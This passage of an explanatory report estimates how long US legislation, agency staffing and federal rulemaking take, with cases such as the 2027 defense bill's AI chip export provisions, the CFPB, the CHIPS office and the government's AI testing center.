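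Most bills that the House considers come up under *suspension of the rules*, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote of the members voting. The procedure suits bills that both parties support, and leaders can schedule several for one day.

For a more contested bill, leaders turn to the Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine of the 13 seats. The committee writes a resolution that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The House debates the resolution for about an hour and votes on it before taking up the bill, which needs only a simple majority to pass. A united majority party can finish all this within days.

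The difference matters for bills with moderate support from both parties. On December 1, 2026, the House passed a bill to speed up federal permits for energy projects by 249 to 176. The bill would have failed under suspension, which would have required 284 votes.

Members can also bypass their leaders. If 218 of them sign a *discharge petition*, they can force a vote on a bill that a committee has held for 30 legislative days. When the leaders oppose the bill, this requires some members of the majority to defy them publicly.

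### Unanimous consent and holds in the Senate

The Senate moves fastest by *unanimous consent*. The majority leader or another senator asks to take up a bill, and if nobody objects, the Senate does so at once. Senators can also agree unanimously to limit debate and amendments, and they can pass an unopposed bill in minutes.

A single objection blocks this route. A senator who intends to object can tell the leader in advance, which is called a *hold*, and the leader then usually does not ask for unanimous consent. If the bill has 60 supporters, the leader can use cloture instead. But cloture takes up floor time, and leaders will not spend a week on a minor bill, so in practice one senator can stop such a bill even when nearly everyone else supports it.

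### How many days cloture takes

Without unanimous consent, the Senate must vote on a *motion to proceed* before it can take up a bill. Senators can debate this motion without limit, so the bill's supporters often need cloture to end that debate. They may then need cloture again to end debate on the bill.

In each round, at least 16 senators sign and file a cloture motion. The Senate waits through one full day of session, then votes on the motion on the next session day. If 60 senators vote yes, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours before the Senate votes on the matter itself, which needs a simple majority to pass.

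The table shows how long two rounds take if the leader files on a Monday, the Senate meets on weekdays, and opponents use all their time. In the middle column, the Senate stays in session day and night after each cloture vote. In the right-hand column, it meets from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. In both, it holds each cloture vote at 11 a.m.

| Step | Sitting through the night | Sitting ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
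| Leader files cloture on the motion to proceed | Monday, week 1 | Monday, week 1 |
| Senate votes for cloture | Wednesday, week 1 | Wednesday, week 1 |
| The 30 hours end, the Senate takes up the bill, and the leader files cloture on it | Thursday, week 1 | Monday, week 2 |
| Senate votes for cloture again | Monday, week 2 | Wednesday, week 2 |
| The 30 hours end and the Senate votes on the bill | Tuesday, week 2 | Monday, week 3 |
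| Session days used | 7 | 11 |

This schedule leaves no time for ordinary debate before the leader files for cloture on the bill. If a committee has rewritten the bill as one large amendment, the leader may also need cloture on that amendment, which can add another 30 hours. The table also assumes the leader has 60 votes each time. The GENIUS Act failed its first cloture vote and won the second after 11 more days of negotiation.

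Senators usually give up much of the debate time they could claim. In 2021 and 2022 the Senate held 270 successful cloture votes, according to Brookings. Debating for 30 hours after each one would have taken 8,100 hours, but the Senate was in session for only 2,042. Many of those votes concerned nominations, some of which have a much shorter limit on debate.

Even so, the possibility that a bill will take the full time shapes the Senate's schedule. At 60 hours per bill, 2,042 hours is enough for 34 contested bills in two years if the Senate does nothing else, but it also has to confirm the president's nominees and pass spending bills. The majority leader can therefore give a week of floor time to only a few contested bills, and a bill's sponsors have to persuade the leader that theirs is worth the time.

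Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. They could instead try to lower the threshold for bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

### Recesses, elections and the last weeks

Floor time is scarce partly because Congress meets on fewer days than a normal workplace is open. In 2021–22, the House met on 336 of 730 days and the Senate on 370. An average session lasted 4.0 hours in the House and 5.5 in the Senate. Some were *pro forma* sessions, which last a few minutes and normally include no votes. Members spend much of the rest of their time in committee or in their home states, and both chambers usually take a long break in August.

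Election years leave even less time for votes because members go home in the fall to campaign. In every Congress from 1993–94 to 2019–20, the House took fewer recorded votes in the election year than in the year before. The pandemic made the drop larger in 2020, but in 2022 the House took more votes than in 2021. A contested bill that leaves committee in July of an election year may still have only a few weeks to get a vote before November.

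The weeks after the election are much busier. Legis1 found that Congresses nearly double their output after day 534, so close to half of their laws arrive in roughly the last quarter of the term. Sponsors stand to lose bills they have worked on for two years, and a party about to lose its majority has a reason to settle for what it can get.

The permitting bill is an example from the current session. Forty-six House Democrats and 15 Senate Democrats voted for it, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. But such a session has limited time. Government funding expires after December 11, and leaders were spending much of early December on an extension of about three months. A bill with neither a deadline nor an agreement among leaders by this stage will probably have to start again in January.

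### From final passage to the president's desk

After Congress passes a bill, clerks prepare and check the official text, and the presiding officers of both chambers sign it before it goes to the president. The president's 10 days to sign or veto it start only when Congress delivers it, and the Constitution sets no deadline for delivery.

Congress usually sends a bill to the president soon after passing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval* (2022) measured this delay for more than 500 conference reports (compromise texts negotiated by the two chambers) from 1989 to 2022. The average was between 1 and about 10 days in each Congress for which it gives a figure. More than 40 of the reports went to the president on the day they passed. Trump signed the permitting bill on December 3, two days after the House vote, according to AP's *Trump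 signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

Some delays are deliberate. In 1991 Senate leaders held back an unemployment benefits bill for eight days while they looked for votes to override an expected veto. Congress has also delayed a bill so that the president's 10 days to act on it would not run out during a recess, when he might have been able to block it without giving Congress a chance to override him. The longest wait in the data was 176 days, for a bill from the 105th Congress (1997–98), and the reason is unclear.

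### How must-pass bills shorten the wait

A sponsor who attaches a proposal to the annual defense authorization can avoid most of these obstacles. That bill has become law every year for more than six decades, and committee leaders plan their year around it. An attached proposal needs no floor time or cloture votes of its own. A veto is also less of a threat, because the president would have to reject the whole bill to block the proposal. When Trump vetoed the defense authorization in December 2020, Congress overrode him within days.

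The main drawback of attaching a proposal to the defense bill is that the sponsor has to narrow it. The House and Senate pass or draft separate versions of the bill, and a small group of leaders then negotiates a final text. These leaders usually want approval from the chairs of the committees that would normally handle an attached proposal. Each of those chairs can demand changes or keep the proposal out, so companies and the White House lobby hardest at that stage. Members then vote on the whole package, often with no chance to amend it, so few examine the attached proposals closely.

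A must-pass bill can also stall over an unrelated dispute. In July 2026, Senate Democrats blocked the 2027 defense authorization bill from coming up for debate. The cloture vote on the motion to proceed was 50 to 46 in favor, 10 short of the 60 needed. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the bill had become "a referendum on the Iran war," according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The parties were also fighting over total spending, according to Guldogan (2026), *US Senate blocks $1.15 trillion defense authorization bill*. John Thune, the Republican leader, supported the bill but switched his vote to no so that he could ask for a second vote, which Senate rules allow only someone on the winning side to do.

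The House passed its version eight days later by only 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's text. Anything attached to the bill had to wait while the leaders resolved unrelated disputes.

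### AI chips in the 2027 defense bill

Proposals to limit exports of AI chips to China have been through this process twice. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks tried to attach the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

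Supporters tried again in July 2026 with three measures, and the Chinese government objected publicly (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

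Their prospects improved sharply in November. Nvidia was facing allegations that one of its large customers had helped supply restricted chips to China, and House leaders from both parties backed adding limits to the defense bill. On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Business Times also pointed to the election, since Republicans could set the terms in December but would have to negotiate with Democratic majorities from January.

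On December 3 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three measures for the final bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks as saying he was the last leader whose agreement the negotiators needed. As of December 4 the negotiators had not released the text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, but enactment in December now looks likely.

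Those sources said the three measures had changed little, but at least one became weaker. The Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from servicing some machines already in China. The new version would let them do so with American permission. Lau and colleagues write that in November lawmakers were also circulating provisions from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, which is not one of the three that Scott approved.

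It is less clear what happened to the main ban. Lau and colleagues describe the November draft of the AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland, writing a few days later, describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line. Negotiators may have shortened the ban, or the two accounts may cover different provisions.

If Trump signs the defense authorization in December, it will have taken about seven months from the publication of the House text. The Chip Security Act will have taken about 19 months from its introduction in the House in May 2025. The defense bill gave it a route to passage, but its sponsors had to wait for a year in which congressional leaders would agree to include it.

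Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill does not speed up the agency that must carry it out. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require the tracking, so exporters would not have to do it until the department acted. The defense authorization that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, included new limits on American investment in Chinese technology. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the law authorized $150 million to implement them and gave the government 450 days, until March 2027, to do so.

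## How long does an agency take to hire the people who will run a new law?

A new office needs money, a director and staff before it can draft a rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) opened a year after Congress created it and got its first director almost six months later. The Commerce Department office for chip factory subsidies was inviting companies to apply within seven months. Both offices had guaranteed money from the start, unlike most new offices.

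### Waiting for an appropriation

An agency may employ only as many people as Congress funds each year, under a statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). An authorization alone is therefore not enough to let an agency hire.

Appropriations are usually late. The fiscal year starts on October 1, and since fiscal 1977 Congress has passed all its regular spending bills by that date only four times, most recently for fiscal 1997. In other years it usually passes a *continuing resolution*, which funds agencies for weeks or months at roughly last year's level. The standard terms bar agencies from starting any activity that had no funding the year before, so a new office can exist in law for months without being able to hire anyone.

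The extension that congressional leaders were negotiating in early December would last until about March 2027. If Congress created an office in January, the office would probably have to wait until the extension ended to get its own money, and longer if Congress passed another one. It could get money sooner if Congress wrote an exception, called an *anomaly*, into the resolution, or if the parent department had existing funds whose legal purpose was broad enough to cover the office.

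Most hiring stops if funding lapses. The lapse in the fall of 2025 set a record for length. It forced agencies' personnel chiefs to cancel their annual forum, according to the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

### How long one hire takes

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM's target for fiscal 2026 and 2027 is 80 days.

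The count starts when a manager confirms the need to hire someone, usually by sending a request to human resources, and ends on the new employee's first day. It therefore leaves out the wait for an appropriation and the time spent deciding which jobs the office needs. The average also has survivorship bias because it excludes failed searches.

*Updated Guidance and Reporting Requirements for Time to Hire* (Hinton, 2024) sets out other rules that make the average a poor guide for a new office. Agencies leave senior executives and political appointees out of the overall figure, though a new office needs its leaders first. They include internal promotions, which are probably quicker because the person already works there. When a manager hires from a list of candidates that a colleague's search produced, the count starts with the second manager's request, so the months spent making the list are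 not counted again.

Agencies also sometimes miscount. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO's inspector general found GAO had left some data out of its fiscal 2024 figure and had been inconsistent about when hiring started.

A new office has extra work to do before it can advertise jobs. An agency can reuse an existing analysis of the duties and skills for a familiar job, but it has to write a new one for a job unlike any other in the agency. Since 2025, agencies have also had to test applicants' skills instead of ranking them by how they rate themselves. That should help an office find people who can evaluate an AI model, but someone has to design the test and judge the results.

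The office also can't hire everyone at once. Suppose the head is hired first, then three division chiefs, then the staff. At 101 days per round, the three rounds take 303 days, or about 10 months. At OPM's target of 80 days, they would take eight months. The first section allowed the warehouse office eight months for recruitment, which looks slightly optimistic unless the office could recruit some staff before all the chiefs arrived.

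### Security clearances and Senate votes

Some employees need a security clearance, which can take longer than the hiring. In 2024, the fastest 90% of new top-secret cases at the government's main vetting agency took about eight months on average. In the meantime, an employee can often start on unclassified work or get an interim clearance. An agency might need few cleared staff for a rule on safety paperwork, but people who test whether an AI model can help build a weapon would probably need to see classified material.

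If the law requires the Senate to confirm the head of the office, the wait is harder to predict. Nominees waited more than six months on average under President Biden, compared with a little over two months under President Reagan. Those averages don't include the weeks or months the White House spends choosing and vetting a candidate before the nomination.

In the fall of 2025 Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedures to let it confirm large groups of lower-level nominees in one vote. This saves floor time if the majority wants to confirm the nominees. From January 2027 a Democratic majority will decide when to vote on Trump's nominees, so the change may not help nominees Democrats dislike.

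Congress can avoid the problem by letting a department's secretary appoint the head of the office. Congress then gives up its say in who gets the job, but the office can have a leader within weeks.

### How to hire faster

*Direct-hire authority* lets an agency hire a qualified applicant without ranking everyone who applied or giving veterans the usual preference, though the agency still has to advertise the job. OPM can grant this authority for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, and in late 2023 it did so for several kinds of AI work across the government.

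Direct hire can save only a limited amount of time. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group, split the 101-day average into 55 days from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 days from then to the first day of work. Direct hire mainly shortens the first part. If it cut those 55 days in half, one hire would take about 74 days, and three successive rounds would take about seven months instead of ten. To save more time, the agency would have to speed up background checks and other steps after the offer. The 101-day average already includes direct hires, so an ordinary competitive search may well take longer.

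Some managers never use these shortcuts because they don't know about them. In fiscal 2024, 26% of hiring managers were unaware of their flexible hiring options, according to the same group.

Higher pay can prevent a failed search, which might add another two months or so, but it doesn't remove any steps from the hiring process. The government's standard pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Congress has let some agencies pay more. It told the CFPB, for example, to offer pay and benefits comparable to the Federal Reserve Board's.

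The fastest way to staff a new office is to assign lawyers and economists from elsewhere in the department, which can be done within days or weeks and saves most of the 101 days. These assignments, called *details*, are temporary, and they leave the employees' usual offices short of staff. A department that has recently lost many staff will have fewer people to lend.

Agencies can also borrow staff from outside the federal government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Universities, state governments and certain nonprofits can lend an employee for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. If both sides are willing, they can often arrange this in weeks. But the act does not cover staff from private companies, which employ many of the people who know the most about frontier AI. Someone who leaves such a company for government may have to sell stock in it or stay out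 of decisions that affect its value.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 21, 2010, funded the Bureau from the Federal Reserve's earnings, so it did not have to wait for an appropriation. The act also let the Treasury Department run the Bureau until it had a director. In September Obama put Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, in charge of setting up the Bureau as an adviser, a role that did not require Senate confirmation.

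The Bureau drew roughly $160 million from the Federal Reserve in fiscal 2011. It hired new people and took over staff from the banking regulators whose consumer protection work it inherited. It had roughly 500 employees when it opened on July 21, 2011, about 750 by the end of that year, and nearly 1,000 by September 2012.

Getting a director took longer. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone until Congress changed the Bureau's structure. Obama nominated Richard Cordray in July, and a cloture vote on his nomination failed in December, with 53 senators in favor and 45 against. On January 4, 2012, Obama appointed Cordray without the Senate's consent, arguing that it was in recess.

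Until then, for almost six months, the Bureau had hundreds of employees and could enforce the consumer laws it had inherited, but it could not use many of its new powers, such as supervising payday lenders. The appointment was legally doubtful, and the Supreme Court later invalidated three labor board appointments made the same day. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, three years after enactment, and he then ratified the Bureau's earlier actions.

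Having the staff did not guarantee a rule, as the long delay to the small-business lending rule shows.

### The CHIPS Program Office

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, provided $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. Congress appropriated the money in the act itself and let the Commerce Department spend up to 2% of it, or $780 million, on running the program. The department had already asked the industry how such a program should work in January 2022, more than six months before the law passed.

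Commerce put the office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. That gave the office a payroll, lawyers and a personnel department from the first day. Six weeks after enactment, Commerce named Mike Schmidt, a former Treasury official, as director, a job that did not require Senate confirmation.

The office invited its first applications on February 28, 2023. By August the CHIPS staff, including a separate research office, had more than 140 people. They also wrote a rule to keep funded companies from expanding chip production in China. The final version came out in September 2023, about 13 months after the act became law.

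Distributing the money took longer. The first preliminary agreement, which did not bind the government, offered $35 million to the defense company BAE Systems in December 2023. The first final award went to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, in September 2024. Much of that time went into negotiating with companies, so it is weak evidence of how long hiring takes.

| Months after enactment | CFPB | CHIPS Program Office |
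|---|---|---|
| Someone in charge of the set-up | 2 | 1.4 |
| Director | 17.5 | 1.4 |
| Opening, or first call for applications | 12 | 6.6 |
| Staff after one year | About 500 | More than 140, with the research office |
| First preliminary award | Not applicable | 16 |
| First final award | Not applicable | 25.5 |

The CFPB was harder to set up than the CHIPS office because it was an entire agency rather than part of one. But both probably show how fast a set-up can go under good conditions, since they had money from the day of enactment and a president who wanted them to succeed. A regulator that starts during a continuing resolution, or under an administration that doubts the law, will probably take longer.

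### The 2025 freeze and staff cuts

On January 20, 2025, President Trump barred agencies from filling vacant civilian jobs or creating new ones, with exceptions for areas such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. He extended the freeze twice, the second time to October 15. In February, he ordered a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four people who left.

When the last extension ended, he replaced the freeze with a system of approvals. Each agency now needs an annual staffing plan and a committee to approve every job the agency creates or fills. A new office needs this permission for each position as well as the money to pay for it. An administration can speed up or slow down the office's hiring, depending on whether it supports the office, without changing the law.

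About 317,000 employees left the government in 2025 and 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. That is almost five departures for each hire. About 154,000 left through the deferred resignation program, which offered employees months of paid leave if they agreed to quit.

Agencies later had to refill some of those jobs. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the government's workforce, matched 20,557 people who took the offer with later hires in the same unit and occupation. Replacements on the standard pay scale were 1.4 grades more junior on average, and about 63% of the new hires had never worked for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* (2026). This matters because new offices depend on colleagues who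 already know how to write a rule and get it through review.

Many of the people who manage hiring left too. The Office of Personnel Management lost 35% of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* (2026). In January 2026, nearly half of the members of the Chief Human Capital Officers Council, most of them agency personnel chiefs, had been in their jobs for less than a year.

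OPM is now trying to recruit again, at least in technology. In August 2026 it told agencies to prioritize technology jobs in their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). Junior engineers would be useful to an AI regulator, but they can't replace people who have tested advanced models or written regulations.

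### The government's AI testing center

The federal government has had a small team for testing frontier AI since the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute was part of NIST and did not have to wait for Congress, because no statute created it. It got its first director in February 2024. In March Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it, and in August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It published its first results from testing a new model in November 2024, a year after the announcement. That is about as long as the CFPB took to open, even though the institute had no rule to write or nominee to confirm.

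The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns lost the director's job in April 2026, within days of his appointment. The White House had learned that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His case shows how hard these jobs are to fill, since many people with the right experience got it at the companies the center tests.

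Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and left in July. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, an official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, was already considering candidates. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the institute in 2024, left at about the same time. In early November the center still had no permanent head, and Raman was running it alongside the rest of NIST, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

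ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Budget slides from NIST (2026) give $11 million, and IFP, a think tank that wants the center to grow, gives $15 million. The higher figures may include money from other parts of NIST. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for the computing power they need to run tests.

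Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that the center could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the center permanent by law, said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST planned to raise the center's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. But Congress has not passed a full-year appropriation, so NIST would have to take the money for the increase from other work.

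The center is still looking for staff, and in March 2026 it invited AI experts to apply (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Recruiting has probably become harder since then. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and researchers often choose jobs partly for the chance to publish.

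Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the test results, though others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

The center would also supply only some of the staff a regulator needs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks such as testing models, making voluntary agreements with companies and helping to develop voluntary standards, none of which involves writing a binding rule. The office that the FRONTIER Act would create could borrow the center's testers, if enough of them stay, but it would have to find its regulatory lawyers and economists elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

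## How long does an agency take to write a rule?

Estimates of the typical time to write an important federal rule range from 13 months to almost eight years. They differ partly because researchers counted different rules and started measuring at different points. But agencies' speeds also vary a great deal, because the law limits how long only a few of the steps can take, and the longest steps have no limit.

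### The steps and their time limits

Before drafting a rule, officials gather data, work out what it might cover and ask their managers to approve the project. Agency officials told GAO in 2009 that this early work has no set length and sometimes takes a major part of the process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows 12 to 36 months for it in its rulemaking flowchart. If Congress has ordered the rule, the agency doesn't have to decide whether to regulate, but it still has to learn the subject.

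An agency can also publish an *advance notice of proposed rulemaking* to ask the public for information before proposing a rule. NHTSA did this for rear-view cameras in 2009. The step is usually optional, and it adds a round of comments.

Lawyers, economists and technical staff then draft the rule and a preamble that explains it. If they expect the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, an executive order requires them to compare its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analysis for a group of seven drinking-water rules, according to GAO.

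Two laws from 1980 add steps. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to study how a rule would affect small businesses, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to get White House approval for new forms and reports. The paperwork review adds little time because the public can comment on the forms and the proposal together. If a rule would significantly affect many small businesses, EPA, OSHA and the CFPB must also consult a panel of them, which takes about three months, according to Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking*. The Commerce Department does not have to convene such a panel.

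The proposal then goes to OIRA, normally for up to 90 days, before the agency publishes it. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but under a 1993 executive order, agencies should allow at least 60 days in most cases. OSHA generally allows 30 to 90 days and usually agrees when companies ask for more, according to Plant Engineering's *Long OSHA rulemaking process gives everyone a voice*.

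No general law limits how long the agency may take to answer the comments. It must respond to the important ones, or a court may strike down the rule. If it changes the proposal, it may also have to redo its economic analysis. Transportation Department officials told GAO that they needed about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to the final rule. SEC officials said they finished some rules within six months of the proposal. Both estimates include any final review outside the agency.

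The table adds up the stages of a plausible schedule for a significant rule without a small-business panel or an advance notice. Its figures come from different agencies, so the total is only illustrative.

| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early research and planning | 12 | Low end of OSHA's estimate |
| Drafting and economic analysis | 9 | Same as in the warehouse example |
| OIRA review of the proposal | 3 | Usual limit |
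| Comment period | 2 | Usual minimum for a significant rule |
| Answers to comments, revision and second OIRA review | 18 | Transportation Department's estimate |
| Total | 44 | |

The department in the warehouse example needed only 24 months because it skipped the year of early research and took 10 months instead of 18 after the comment period closed. Those assumptions suit a rule that covers a familiar subject and has few opponents.

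### White House review

OIRA can extend its 90-day review to 120 days, but reviews often take longer. During the Obama administration, the consumer group Public Citizen found 23 rules delayed at OIRA by a combined 4,136 days, according to The Hill's *Obama administration blamed for massive regulatory delays*. That is about 180 days per rule. Public Citizen also found that OIRA missed its limit on six of the eight significant rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2011, according to RAPS's *Report Highlights Negative Effects of Regulations*.

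Formal OIRA review makes up a small part of the average rule's total time. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* combined two sets of data for five years between 2002 and 2012 and put the share at 3% to 9% for the most costly rules, with an average of 5.8%. For a rule that takes 2.4 years, 5.8% is about 51 days. These figures leave out informal talks with OIRA before the review and the extra analysis an agency does because it expects hard questions, and nobody has good data on either.

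OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules that GAO studied in 2009, and its reviews led to changes in 10 of them. In four of those cases, the agency changed the binding text. For example, the FDA required makers of dietary supplements to keep samples for two years instead of three.

Until February 2025, independent regulatory agencies such as the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission did not have to send their rules to OIRA for review. President Trump then ordered them to submit their significant rules, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The four SEC rules that GAO studied took just over a year on average without this step. Two 90-day reviews would extend a one-year process to 18 months.

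The order also lets the White House hold back rules from agencies that Congress set up to be partly independent of the president. This would matter if Congress gave the job of writing AI rules to the Federal Trade Commission, but it makes no difference to an AI office inside the Commerce Department, because OIRA already reviewed that department's significant rules.

### Why the measurements disagree

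The public record shows when an agency publishes a rule but often not when it started work, so researchers have to choose a starting point. GAO picked 16 significant rules at random, four each from the SEC, the Transportation Department, EPA and the FDA, and asked the agencies for their best estimates of when work began. The rules, all finished between January 2006 and May 2008, took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

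Rules took an average of about one year at the SEC, three at the Transportation Department, five and a half at EPA and seven at the FDA. Each average covers only four rules, which is a very small sample. An FDA rule on drug labels took 13 years, and without it the agency's average would be about five. GAO also warned that the 16 rules did not represent all agencies or all rules. A rule's size explained little of the variation, since some smaller rules took as long as major ones.

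Two larger studies measured time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, and reached opposite conclusions. *Written Testimony of Robert Weissman* (2016) presented Public Citizen's figures to Congress as evidence of harmful delay. From 1996 to 2016, agencies finished 736 *economically significant* rules, roughly the same group as major rules, in an average of 2.4 years. The 51 that began with an advance notice averaged 4.4 years. Those that also required an analysis of the effect on small businesses averaged 4.7 years.

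A study in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, found that 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014 took a median of 401 days, or 13 months. The median was 440 days without the 22 rules that agencies issued with no earlier proposal or listing in the agenda. The magazine argued that agencies face too few obstacles.

Much of this gap comes from comparing an average with a median. If five rules take 6, 12, 13, 36 and 96 months, the median is 13 months but the average is almost 33. The rules in the Cato study were similarly uneven, with about 46% taking less than a year and 11% taking more than five. The median is a good guide to how long an ordinary major rule takes, but not to the slow ones, which include many of the most disputed.

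The average also depends on which agencies issued the rules. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 262 of the 736 rules in Public Citizen's count and took 1.7 years on average. Many of its rules update Medicare payments every year, so the staff can start from last year's text. The other agencies' rules averaged about 2.8 years. The Labor Department averaged 5.4 years and EPA 3.8. The Commerce Department averaged 1.9 years, but it finished only 13 economically significant rules in two decades.

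OSHA is an extreme case. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO counted from OSHA's first public request for information or, if there was none, from the standard's first appearance in the regulatory agenda. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding test that courts apply to OSHA's standards. OSHA also regulates nearly every industry, so its staff often have to visit workplaces to find out how a hazard arises.

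Some researchers measure only from when the agency publishes its proposal, which leaves out years of work. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. EPA took an average of four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish, so counting from the proposal would miss almost three-quarters of the total.

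In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) used this later start, the proposal, to time rules from the Interior Department, which manages public land and wildlife. From 1976 to 1990, the department finished about 65% of its rules within a year of the proposal and 90% within about two years.

| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules at four agencies | Agencies' own estimates | Average just over 4 years |
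| Weissman | 736 economically significant rules | Unified Agenda | Average 2.4 years, or 4.4 with an advance notice |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules | Unified Agenda | Median 13 months |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards | First public notice or Unified Agenda | Average 7 years 9 months |
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department rules, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 90% within about 2 years |

These figures cover only finished rules, so they have the same survivorship bias as the average time to pass a bill. Public Citizen also counted 6,165 unfinished rules of all kinds, which were 3.2 years old on average. Some of them would never become final. The Trump administration withdrew or paused more than 1,500 rulemakings after taking office in 2017, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Has Stopped or Delayed More Than 1,500 Rulemakings*.

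Liu (2024), in *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, used data from 1999 to 2023 to estimate how often officials turn proposals into final rules. The estimated rate is a little over 70% for officials with no work experience outside the federal government and 80% to 90% for those with the most. The link may not be causal, since managers may give different officials different kinds of rules. If it is causal, an AI office would have another reason to recruit from outside the federal government.

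Hardly any researchers measure the full time from a law's enactment to an agency's final rule. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* comes closer than most, matching 348 laws to the draft rules that followed them, but it covers only the Interior Department and doesn't follow rules past the draft stage.

### Has added procedure slowed agencies down?

Many legal scholars think that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to rulemaking that agencies can no longer write rules in a reasonable time, a problem they call *ossification*. They blame the courts most, because judges began to demand detailed explanations and evidence for every important choice. Agencies now spend years preparing a rule to survive a lawsuit, and some avoid rulemaking altogether and rely on informal guidance.

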